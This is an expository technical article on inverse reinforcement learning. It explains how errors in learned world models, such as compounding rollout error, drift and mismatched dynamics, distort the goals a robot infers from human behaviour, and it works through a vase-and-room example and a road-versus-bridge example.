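# How errors in learned world models distort the goals an agent attributes to humans

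## What goal inference needs from a world model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour and returns a reward function, which describes the person's goals by giving numerical scores to situations or to changes between them. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this roughly corresponds to what economists call revealed preference. Engineers use IRL for two purposes. One is to build a machine that copies a skill, in which case a wrong reward function does little harm as long as the copy performs well. The other is to find out what the person was after, which requires the reward function to be right.

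To infer a person's goal from their actions, an observer needs some forecast of where those actions lead. A driver who turns left may like the left-hand road or may want the shop at the end of it, and an observer who doesn't know where the roads go can't tell which. An artificial agent gets its forecasts from a world model (or dynamics model), a learned model of how a situation changes when someone takes an action. This narrow sense of "world model" is enough for goal inference, but the term is also used much more broadly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and its own definition covers the state transitions of the whole physical world.

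### A walk across a room

Suppose a household robot watches Alice cross a room to reach a door. A vase stands directly between her and the door, and she walks around it. The scene is adapted from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), where it takes place in a small gridworld, a simulated floor of squares.

A *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, here the square Alice stands on and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as a step in one of four directions. Her *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *transition function* $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, a step onto the vase's square very probably leads to a state with a broken vase. The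 *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state according to what she wants. The states, actions, transition function and reward function together form a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward someone can expect from that state on.

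Suppose the straight route takes 15 steps and the detour takes 17. If Alice cares only about the door, the straight route is better by a little under 0.02, so a penalty of 0.02 for breaking the vase would make the detour better. If the robot can predict that the straight route would have broken the vase, it can conclude from her detour that keeping the vase intact is worth at least roughly 0.02 to her. This inference depends on predicting what would have happened on a route Alice never took.

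### From actions to rewards

Inference works poorly under the simplest assumption about Alice, which is that she always does what is best for her. A single mistake by her would rule out her true reward function, and, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

Most current methods assume instead that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, so that better actions are likelier but mistakes occur. With two actions of equal value, the person picks either half the time. If one is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 5, more than 99%. (The scale of the rewards therefore carries meaning. A gap of 0.02 would leave Alice close to tossing a coin, and a person who takes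 the detour reliably must have much more at stake.)

Three equations turn this into a method. The first is the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. $V(s)$ combines the $Q$ values of all available actions into a smooth version of their maximum, hence the word "soft". An algorithm solves the first two equations by working backward from the last step or by repeating them until the values converge. The third equation then gives the probability of each action.

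The agent can now ask how probable Alice's behaviour would be under any reward function it cares to try. For a recorded path of states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p = \sum_t \bigl[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\bigr] + \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The transition function affects which reward fits best only through the expected next value $\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ in the soft Bellman equation, which defines $Q$ and $V$. It also appears in the last sum, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that this sum does not change with the reward function.

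Although the model enters the calculation at only one point, its errors can still do a great deal of damage. $V(s')$ contains the same term for the following step, and so on to the end of the walk, so a consequence twenty steps away affects the present decision through twenty applications of the model, and errors can compound along the way. $V(s)$ also sums over all the actions open to Alice, including those she never takes. The model has to be right about these too, though observing her yields the least data about them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that simple counts of observed transitions converge on the true $T$ if every action is taken infinitely often in every state. A Boltzmann-rational Alice would meet this condition given unlimited time, but no robot will watch her long enough to see many examples of rare actions such as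 breaking the vase.

*Maximum causal entropy* IRL searches for the reward function with the highest likelihood. Its name comes from a second derivation, which describes each state by features, such as whether Alice is on the carpet or whether the vase is broken. Among all policies that produce the same average feature counts as Alice's, it selects the one whose choices are as random as possible. Gleave and Toyer prove that both derivations give the same answer when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm starts with initial weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, runs the resulting policy forward through the transition function and compares the feature counts with Alice's. It then raises the weights of features that appear more often in Alice's behavior than in the policy's, lowers the weights of those that appear less often, and repeats.

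Ziebart and colleagues introduced the original version using 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 test trips, the routes their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. This is good evidence that the approach can predict people's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the learned costs were the drivers' own, because the test only compared routes. The test also didn't measure the effect of model error, because the transition function was a road map of more than 300,000 segments, on which a turn always leads to the same street.

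When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is flawed even with a correct transition function. It scores whole paths, so it can treat a lucky path with a high enough reward as one the person was able to choose. Gleave and Toyer show that this implies a taste for risk. The later causal version fixes this by conditioning each action only on what the person could know at the time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal version to games with very large numbers of players.

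"Boltzmann-rational" has two slightly different meanings in this literature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them. In the first, the person weighs actions as if she will act perfectly from the next step on. In the second, which the equations above express, the values also account for the randomness in her later choices. The transition function enters both in the same place. Real people fit neither exactly, which causes errors separate from any in the world model.

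### Forward and backward models

A *forward model*, the learned counterpart of $T$, predicts the next state from the current state and action. An agent uses it to work out what the person could have done instead. To simulate the straight route, the robot feeds Alice's first step into the model, then feeds in the predicted state with her second step, and so on. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*.

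Sometimes the agent sees only the result of the behaviour. The robot may arrive after Alice has left and find an intact vase in a room where people have been walking for weeks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a pristine carpet beside a paved path shows that people must have been avoiding the carpet. To draw such conclusions, the agent has to work out how the current state came about. It can use a *backward model*, which predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. Because this model needs the action as an input, *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) trains a separate "backward policy" to propose actions.

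In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) combine backward and forward simulation to infer rewards in experiments with simulated robots. Their algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state to estimate what the person must have done, then forwards from the estimated starting point to predict what a person with the currently guessed reward would do. It adjusts the guess until the two agree. They call their backward model "inverse environment dynamics", which is easy to confuse with the inverse dynamics model used in robotics to predict the action that connects two known states. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists forward, backward and inverse models as separate types, although its backward model predicts the previous action along with the previous state.

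A backward model needs more than physics. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s\mid a,s') \propto T(s'\mid s,a)\,p(s\mid a),$$

where $p(s\mid a)$ expresses how often people are in state $s$ when they take action $a$. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. The flight she probably took depends on whether she set out from New York or from Tokyo, and nothing about aircraft settles that. A backward model trained on one group's habits can thus be wrong about another group even though the world works identically for both.

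### True, believed and learned dynamics

So far there has been one transition function. In reality there are three, and they can all differ. Suppose Alice could also squeeze past the vase, and consider the chance that this would knock it over:

| Dynamics | What they govern | Chance that the vase falls |
|---|---|---|
| Believed: how Alice thinks the world works | which action she chooses | 1 in 2 |
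| True: how the world works | what happens after she acts | 1 in 20 |
| Learned: how the robot's model represents the world | how the robot interprets her choice | 0 |

Alice's detour makes sense given what she believes. The robot, whose model perhaps comes from rooms without vases, sees two wasted steps and has to explain them some other way.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, distinguished believed dynamics from true dynamics. In their examples, a player who hits a tennis ball into the net and a driver who skids on an icy road may both be planning well for a world slightly different from the one they are in. Standard IRL treats believed and true dynamics as the same, and with a learned model it treats the learned dynamics as the same as both. A *dynamics mismatch* is a difference between the dynamics that produced the behaviour and those the agent assumes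 when interpreting it.

This puts two demands on the robot's model. To interpret Alice's choices, the robot should use a $T$ in the soft Bellman equation that matches her beliefs, because she acted on those beliefs. To help her afterwards, it needs to know what will really happen. A single model can meet both demands only if Alice is right about the world. If she is wrong, the robot will misread her even with a perfect model of the room.

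### Why rewards are ambiguous even with a perfect model

Let all three sets of dynamics coincide, and let the robot know Alice's policy exactly. It still cannot recover a unique reward function. Rearranging the equations above gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The robot knows $\pi$ and $T$ but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that *any* function of the state can replace $V$, and that each choice yields a different reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. This is plausible because a reward function has more independent numbers than a policy. For example, a room with 100 squares and a vase that is either whole or broken has 200 states. With four actions in each state, the reward function has 800 entries. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 600 independent numbers. The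 other 200 remain free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for continuous states and actions.

Most of this freedom is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. In effect, Alice receives a bonus on entering a state and returns it on leaving, so no route becomes better relative to another. If rewards may also depend on the outcome of an action, reward can be shifted between possible outcomes while keeping their average fixed. Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves only these two ambiguities. Skalse and Abate (2024) restate a result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that neither changes the ranking of policies. With a faultless world model, an inferred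 reward function can therefore differ from the true one in every entry and still rank all of Alice's options correctly.

The guarantee holds for the room where the robot watched Alice. In the formula above, the arbitrary part of $r(s,a)$ depends on that room's transition function $T$. If the furniture is moved, the bonuses and repayments may no longer cancel, so the same rewards can favour routes for which Alice has no preference. Cao and colleagues also show that this ambiguity can be removed by observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, which determines the reward function up to an added constant. Their proof assumes that the transition functions of both environments are known.

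## How forward models accumulate error over long horizons

When the household robot simulates the straight route, every step after the first starts from a state its model predicted. If the first prediction puts Alice a little too far to the left, the next one starts in the wrong place and adds another error. *Compounding error* is error that grows over a rollout in this way. It also affects the values in the soft Bellman equation, which are in effect averages over such rollouts.

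### The recursion and its bound

Suppose for the moment that the world is deterministic. Write $f$ for the true dynamics and $\hat f$ for the learned dynamics. The true path and the rollout start in the same state and use the same actions:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_0 = s_0.$$

Let $d_t$ be the distance between $\hat s_t$ and $s_t$. Its growth depends on two numbers. The *one-step error* $e$ is the largest distance between $\hat f(s,a)$ and $f(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the largest factor by which a single step can stretch the distance between two states. If $L$ is below 1, every step brings states closer together, as when two marbles dropped into a bowl come to rest at the same spot. An $L$ above 1 means that a step can move some states farther apart, as when two pencils standing on their tips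 with slightly different tilts fall in opposite directions.

Adding and subtracting $\hat f(s_t,a_t)$ splits the next error into two parts:

$$d_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t,a_t) - \hat f(s_t,a_t)\rVert}_{\text{old error, stretched}} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\rVert}_{\text{new error}} \le L\,d_t + e.$$

Since $d_0 = 0$, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two, and after $H$ steps

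$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

If $L$ is 1, the sum is $eH$. A backward model that runs on its own predictions follows the same recursion into the past.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also proved the bound for random dynamics, measuring error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They showed that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the world's. An engineer can therefore lower the bound by forcing the model to be smooth, but a model too smooth for the world it describes will have a larger $e$.

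With a one-step error of $e = 0.01$, the bound comes to:

| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 | never above 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 11.8 | grows exponentially |

At $L = 1.2$, a model that is off by one centimetre per step ($e = 0.01$ metres) could misplace Alice by 26 centimetres after ten steps and by about 12 metres after thirty. Halving $e$ would only halve the thirty-step error, while lowering $L$ to 1 would divide it by nearly 40.

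These numbers are upper bounds that a deterministic linear model can reach, but in most other cases the bound is loose, because $L$ describes the worst pair of states anywhere. In a gridworld example from Asadi and colleagues, two people on neighbouring squares both try to step up, but an obstacle blocks one of them and they end up two squares apart, so $L = 2$ for the whole grid. The bound then roughly doubles with each step, even on open floor, where two people who step the same way stay the same distance apart.

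### Why error sometimes levels off

The bound allows error to grow multiplicatively at every step only when $L$ is above 1, although compounding error is often described as growing this way. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) is the main controlled study of when this growth actually happens.

Their main test system has a state of three numbers, which changes according to

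$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t.$$

The matrix $A$ has $\rho$ in every diagonal entry and zeros below the diagonal. This makes $\rho$ the system's only *pole*, the factor by which a disturbance shrinks or grows at each step in the long run. When $\rho$ is between −1 and 1, the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out. Lambert and colleagues drew the other entries of $A$ and $B$ and the actions at random, and added noise $\omega_t$ between −0.01 and 0.01. For each value of $\rho$, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and compared the networks' rollouts with 100 new trajectories.

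In stable systems, the error soon levelled off. Accuracy was about the same whether $\rho$ was very small or just under 0.25, but it fell quickly as $\rho$ approached 1. Beyond 1, the errors grew too fast for the researchers to plot sensibly.

The researchers then varied other properties one at a time. More noise raised the level of the error without making it grow faster over the rollout. Enlarging the state from 3 numbers to 9, 27 and 81 raised the starting error but left its growth rate unchanged, provided the size of $A$'s rows was capped. Without the cap, error compounded much faster in larger states because the larger matrices were also less stable. The amount of training data, the depth of the network and its layer sizes had minimal effect on the linear system.

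Lambert and colleagues also trained models on three simulated robots: Cartpole, which balances a pole on a cart; a quadrotor drone that tries to stay level; and Reacher, an arm that moves its hand to a random target. Errors followed a similar course on the two balancing tasks and a different one on Reacher. No type of model was the most accurate on every robot. One-step error fell as the controllers brought the robots towards their targets, where the training data were probably densest. In many of the simulations, error over long rollouts grew for a while and then levelled off or rose slowly.

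A constant error can still be large. In a stable system the true state stays within a limited range, which limits how wrong any reasonable prediction can be. On the linear system, always predicting zero did about as well as the neural networks. Lambert and colleagues report that the error usually levelled off when the predictions were already useless for control. The design of the experiment also contributed to the errors. It drew a new $B$ for every trajectory, so no model could have learned what the actions do, and setting $B$ to zero cut the error about a hundredfold. The study is good evidence that the system's dynamics largely determine the shape of the error curve, but weaker evidence of how large the error will be for a model that can learn the effects of actions.

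Graph world models represent the world as a network of nodes, such as tools or agents, with edges for the relations between them. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derived the same bound for these models when the edges stay fixed. In place of $L$, their bound has the product of two factors, one for the shape of the network and one for the model's weights, so an error can spread further in a densely connected network than in a chain. They tested six types of model on seven kinds of simulated network, each with 50 nodes, over 1 to 48 steps.

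A plain graph convolutional network failed, with a median squared error of 0.58 after one step and 0.99 from step 16 on. Its error was already so large after one step that compounding can't be the main reason. A message-passing network's error started at 0.0018, fell to 0.0002 by step 8 and was still below 0.0003 at step 48. The amplification factor did not reliably predict the final error. The complete graph, in which every node connects to every other, had the largest factor (225, against 9 for the chain) but the lowest median error at 32 steps. Scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have most of the connections, had a factor of only 24, yet some rollouts diverged in all three repetitions. Song and Cai argue that the factor predicts how fast error grows, and they find a positive association, but the median growth rates for all seven kinds of network were close to zero or negative. When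 they deliberately disturbed the fixed-edge models, the disturbances died away, much as in Lambert and colleagues' stable systems.

### Drift into unfamiliar states

The bound assumes that $e$ holds in every state, but training guarantees only a small average error on states like those in the data. A rollout can leave those states. For example, small errors might push the simulated Alice half into a wall, and the data contain no steps from there. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call such an impossible state a "fake" input. The one-step error is therefore likely to rise as the rollout goes on, even if the dynamics don't amplify earlier errors.

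Errors accumulate because a one-step model is trained on true states but receives its own outputs as inputs during a rollout. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same mismatch in models that generate video in response to a player's actions. These models train on clean recorded frames but then have to continue from frames they generated.

Drift depends on *coverage*, which is how well the training data include the states and actions the model will be used on. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured this dependence by training a model on one policy's behaviour and testing it, without retraining, on policies that differed more and more from the original. The model's error rose with the difference, but more training data lowered the error on the original policy and slowed the rise. This is encouraging for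 predictions about routes close to the ones Alice takes, but less so for routes that nobody takes.

A rollout can also depart from the data because the world changes in ways the training left out. Song and Cai trained some models on networks with fixed edges and others on networks with changing edges, then tested both on changing edges. Training on changing edges cut the 32-step error by a factor of 11 and helped in all 36 paired comparisons. In such networks, a wrongly predicted edge sends information to the wrong nodes at the next step, and the resulting node errors lead to more wrong edges.

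The drift is visible in video prediction. Luan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resistant Navigation World Model with Anchored Epipolar Guidance*, tested models that predict what a moving robot's camera will see 1 to 16 seconds ahead, using four navigation datasets. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On the RECON dataset, the FID of a standard model that generates frames in sequence rose from 52 at one second to 113 at sixteen. Over the same range, FID rose from 47 to 77 for their own model, which first predicts a few widely spaced "anchor" frames directly from the real footage and then fills in the frames between them.

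Image quality matters only indirectly for goal inference, because a sharp image can still show the wrong place. Luan and colleagues therefore also measured whether the generated scenes shifted as the robot's movements implied. The error in these shifts rose from 80 to 107 for the standard model and from 63 to 81 for theirs. Changing the order of prediction made the frames look better, but fixing the geometry also required constraints on how points may move between frames. The better predictions led to somewhat better plans. With the same planning algorithm on RECON, the average position error over four seconds fell from 3.18 to 2.78. On another dataset, SCAND, one of the two planners tested improved only from 2.72 to 2.69.

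Comparing short and long videos can mislead if the long ones also show harder scenes. To address this, *WorldCycle* (2026) matches the structure of the camera's path across rollouts of 125, 253 and 381 frames, so that differences between them come mainly from accumulated error. Some paths return to their starting point, where the last frame should match the first.

### Averaging over several futures

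Suppose a cat also crosses Alice's room, passing the vase on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A model that must give a single prediction, and is trained to minimise squared error, does best by predicting the average of the two paths, which goes through the vase. More data won't help, because the average is already the best prediction under that training. The average is also one of the impossible states that cause drift when fed back into the model.

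Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, tested world models on an animation of a square and a ball moving in a box. Each time one of them hits a wall, it either bounces normally or reverses course, with equal probability. The models watched 16 frames and predicted the next 16. The researchers could list every possible future, so they checked whether each prediction was close to one of them and whether the predictions together covered them all. On a combined error score, where perfect prediction would get 1.00, a deterministic model scored 17.1 and a stochastic model of the same architecture, which draws random samples of the future, scored 4.31.

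A deterministic model makes only one prediction, so it is at a disadvantage on the combined score, which rewards covering several futures. But it also did badly on the part of the test that ignores coverage, where its prediction was typically 15.7 from the nearest possible future, compared with 4.35 for the new stochastic model's samples. An earlier stochastic model scored 14.4, not much better than the deterministic one, so most of the gain came from the new model's design rather than from randomness alone.

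Porcher and colleagues tested a stochastic and a deterministic model on real driving footage from the Waymo dataset. The models had to predict 1.2 seconds of traffic well enough for a detector to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the predicted frames. The stochastic model scored 20.9 and the deterministic one 15.2, compared with 65.1 for a detector given the true future frames. The stochastic model's error also grew more slowly as the horizon lengthened. However, the researchers scored it by the best of three samples, which favors any model that can make more than one guess. Both models predicted from video alone, without an action as input, so the results concern forecasting in general rather than predicting what a particular action would do.

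### Training on longer predictions

Several methods reduce compounding error, but two 2026 surveys, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* and *World Models* by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, still list it as an open challenge.

One remedy is to train the model on its own outputs, so that it learns to recover from the inputs it will receive in a rollout. Another is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. Asadi, Kim and colleagues trained a separate function for each number of steps up to $H$. The five-step function, for example, takes the true starting state and five actions and predicts the state after the fifth. In their analysis, this reduces the main term in the bound on value error from $H(H-1)/2$ to $H-1$ times a constant, or from 28 to 7 when $H = 8$. A smaller term still grows with the square of $H$. On three simple simulated tasks, with look-ahead of up to eight steps,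 agents using this model did as well as or better than agents using a one-step model. This method requires training $H$ functions instead of one, although in practice the total running time never doubled.

In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 100 steps with a single network that compresses the whole action sequence and predicts only the final state. They also explained why one-step training prepares a model poorly for long rollouts. It weights all transitions equally, although early transitions affect the final state far more than late ones in a system that amplifies errors.

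They compared their network with a model trained on horizons of at most three steps, using recordings of four simulated robots under a trained controller. The table gives the squared error of each:

| Robot | 1 step: long-trained | 1 step: short-trained | 100 steps: long-trained | 100 steps: short-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 25.6 |
| Humanoid | 0.28 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 49.5 |
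| Hopper | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 14.9 |
| Walker | 0.19 | 0.12 | 3.7 | 55.8 |

The short-trained model was more accurate at one step on Hopper and Walker, but at 100 steps it was 55 times worse on Hopper and 15 times worse on Walker. Choosing by one-step accuracy would therefore have selected the wrong model. Models of the short-horizon type also improved when Li and colleagues retrained them on long horizons, which suggests that the training mattered more than the architecture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that direct prediction replaces one difficulty with another, because the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. The gains from long-horizon training are also limited. On Walker, the long-trained model's error rose from 3.7 at 100 steps, the longest horizon in its training, to 18.9 at 200.

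Direct prediction is also less suited to goal inference than to planning towards a known target. The soft Bellman equation needs the state after every step, since Alice may gain or lose something at any of them. An agent can use such a model to predict the state after one step, after two, and so on, but the predictions may not form one consistent path.

### Short rollouts and their price

The simplest remedy is to keep the model's rollouts short. Janner and colleagues did this in *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), a method for training a policy with the help of a learned model. MBPO picks real states from past experience, runs the model for only $k$ steps from each, and trains the policy on the many short rollouts this produces. Every prediction is therefore at most $k$ steps from a real state.

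Janner and colleagues bounded the difference between the reward a policy earns in the model and the reward it earns in the world. With full-length rollouts, the part of the bound that comes from model error is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With $k$-step rollouts, it is proportional to $k/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a single step and 1,500 for fifteen. The bound is smallest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model, because the theory makes very pessimistic assumptions about unfamiliar states. When they included an estimate of how well their models generalised, a positive $k$ was best whenever the model's error was low enough.

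On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the environment to match what a leading model-free method achieved after 3 million. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training gave the best results, but fixing them at a single step preserved much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet policies trained on them did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) sets the length of each rollout by the model's estimated uncertainty instead of a fixed schedule.

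Short rollouts leave out whatever happens later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant stream of reward has only 14% of its total value in the first fifteen steps, so a fifteen-step rollout does not directly capture the other 86%. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot controllers inside a learned model, longer rollouts produced better policies throughout the range tested. The paper suggests this is because the robot receives a reward only if it succeeds, and a longer rollout is more likely to include that success. The pattern on Hopper was the opposite, and longer rollouts presumably help only while the model remains accurate enough.

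MBPO uses a learned estimate of long-run value to account for what happens after its short rollouts, and it can train this estimate because the environment supplies a reward at every step. An agent inferring Alice's goals has no such rewards, so it has to compute long-run values from each reward function it tries, which again requires long-range predictions. Starting from real states still helps it predict immediate consequences. Alice's detour takes her close to the vase, and a rollout of a step or two from there is enough to show that it would have broken. But if she cares about the water that would have soaked into the floorboards by evening, a short rollout ends too early to predict it.

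## How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong reward

An IRL algorithm takes the person's behavior as given and usually treats its world model as fixed, so it can only adjust the reward function. Errors in the world model therefore lead to errors in the inferred reward. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how.

### The road and the bridge

Suppose Alice regularly walks to a town across a river, and the robot records which way she goes. The road is long but safe, and arriving that way is worth 8 to her. An old footbridge gets her there sooner, which is worth 10, but with probability $p$ it drops her in the water, which costs her $F$. If $p = 0.2$ and $F = 10$, the bridge is worth

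$$(1-p)\times 10 - p\times F = 8 - 2 = 6$$

on average, 2 less than the road. Alice is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, meaning that differences in value enter the exponential unscaled. The log-odds of her taking the road (the logarithm of its probability divided by the bridge's) are therefore 2, and she takes it on 88% of her trips.

The robot knows everything except $p$ and $F$. It takes a value $p'$ from its world model and looks for the cost $F'$ that reproduces the log-odds of 2:

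$$8 - \bigl[(1-p')\times 10 - p'F'\bigr] = 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F' = \frac{4}{p'} - 10.$$

With $p' = 0.2$, the robot infers the correct cost of 10. With $p' = 0.02$, it infers 190. If the bridge almost never failed, someone with an ordinary dislike of cold water would usually cross it, so the robot can explain Alice's detours only by inferring that she dreads falling in. With $p' = 0.5$, it infers a cost of −2, as if she enjoyed falling in. At that risk, someone who didn't mind the water would cross on fewer than 5% of trips, because falling means missing the reward of 10. Alice crosses on 12%, and the robot can explain the extra crossings only by inferring that the water appeals to her.

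All three answers fit her choices exactly. The choices depend on $p'$ and $F'$ only through the product $p'(10+F')$, which has to equal 4, so they would be the same whether she feared an unlikely fall or hardly minded a likely one. If the robot underestimates the probability of a fall, the inferred cost can be far too high, and it grows without limit as $p'$ approaches zero. Overestimates can't push the cost below −6, but any $p'$ above 0.4 gives it the wrong sign, and a robot that acted on the result might help Alice get into the river.

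A robot often has to calculate such a risk from many small predictions. If the bridge has ten planks, with a 2.2% chance of slipping on each, Alice gets across with probability $0.978^{10} \approx 0.80$, so the total risk is still 0.2. If the learned slip rate is 6%, less than four percentage points too high, the predicted risk is $1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$ and the inferred cost is about −1.3, which has the wrong sign. A learned rate of 0.2%, two points too low, gives a predicted risk of 2% and an inferred cost of about 192.

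### Why more demonstrations do not help

So far the robot has known the log-odds exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of trips. For estimated log-odds $\ell$, the formula becomes $F' = (\ell + 2)/p' - 10$. With $p' = 0.5$, the inferred cost is −2 after both 100 and 10,000 trips, but the standard error falls from about 0.6 to about 0.06, so more data makes the robot more confident in the same wrong value.

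This problem isn't limited to the bridge. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their analysis of what IRL converges to with unlimited data. They count an inferred reward function as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies the same way. If IRL assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward is still close enough when the assumption is moderately wrong about how people choose. But if the model of the dynamics is wrong, the inferred reward is not close enough under this assumption or the other two standard ones (that people act optimally, or that they maximise causal entropy). Their test is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. General bounds on its size need a distance between reward functions.

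Demonstrations help if the robot also uses them to correct its model. In 10,000 trips, Alice crosses the bridge about 1,190 times and falls about 240 times, which is enough data to learn that $p$ is 0.2. In 100 trips, she crosses only about 12 times and falls two or three times, which is too little data to estimate $p$ reliably.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in a gridworld based on satellite images. A simulated traveller can take shortcuts through forest, where only 30% of steps go as intended, or a longer route over open ground, where 80% do. Standard causal-entropy IRL first estimated the dynamics from the demonstrations, then held them fixed while learning the reward. A method that adjusted the dynamics and the reward together needed far fewer demonstrations to predict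 the traveller's behaviour well. Its learned reward and dynamics also transferred better to a second map. Herman and colleagues attribute the gain to correcting wrongly estimated transitions. However, they gave the traveller perfect knowledge of the terrain, so the test leaves out errors that come from the traveller's mistaken beliefs.

A more accurate model should give a better reward, and one experiment supports this. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) varied the size of the dynamics network from 8 to 256 units per layer on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with random noise added to its movements. The experiment trained the policy on real trajectories, so model error could affect the outcome only through the learned reward. Performance rose as model error fell, most clearly between 8 and 32 units, and the gains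 shrank as the model improved further.

### Which way the error points

The bridge formula is an instance of a simple rule. Write $w$ for what is at stake in an outcome, $\Delta p$ for the true difference an action makes to its probability, and $\Delta p'$ for the difference the model predicts. The person's choices reveal only the product $w\,\Delta p$, so the robot infers

$$w' = w\,\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta p'}.$$

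Falling off the bridge leaves Alice 20 worse off, 10 from missing the goal and 10 from the fall itself. At $p' = 0.5$, the robot infers a loss of only $20 \times 0.2/0.5 = 8$. Since it already knows that missing the goal accounts for a loss of 10, it must infer that the water gives Alice a reward of +2.

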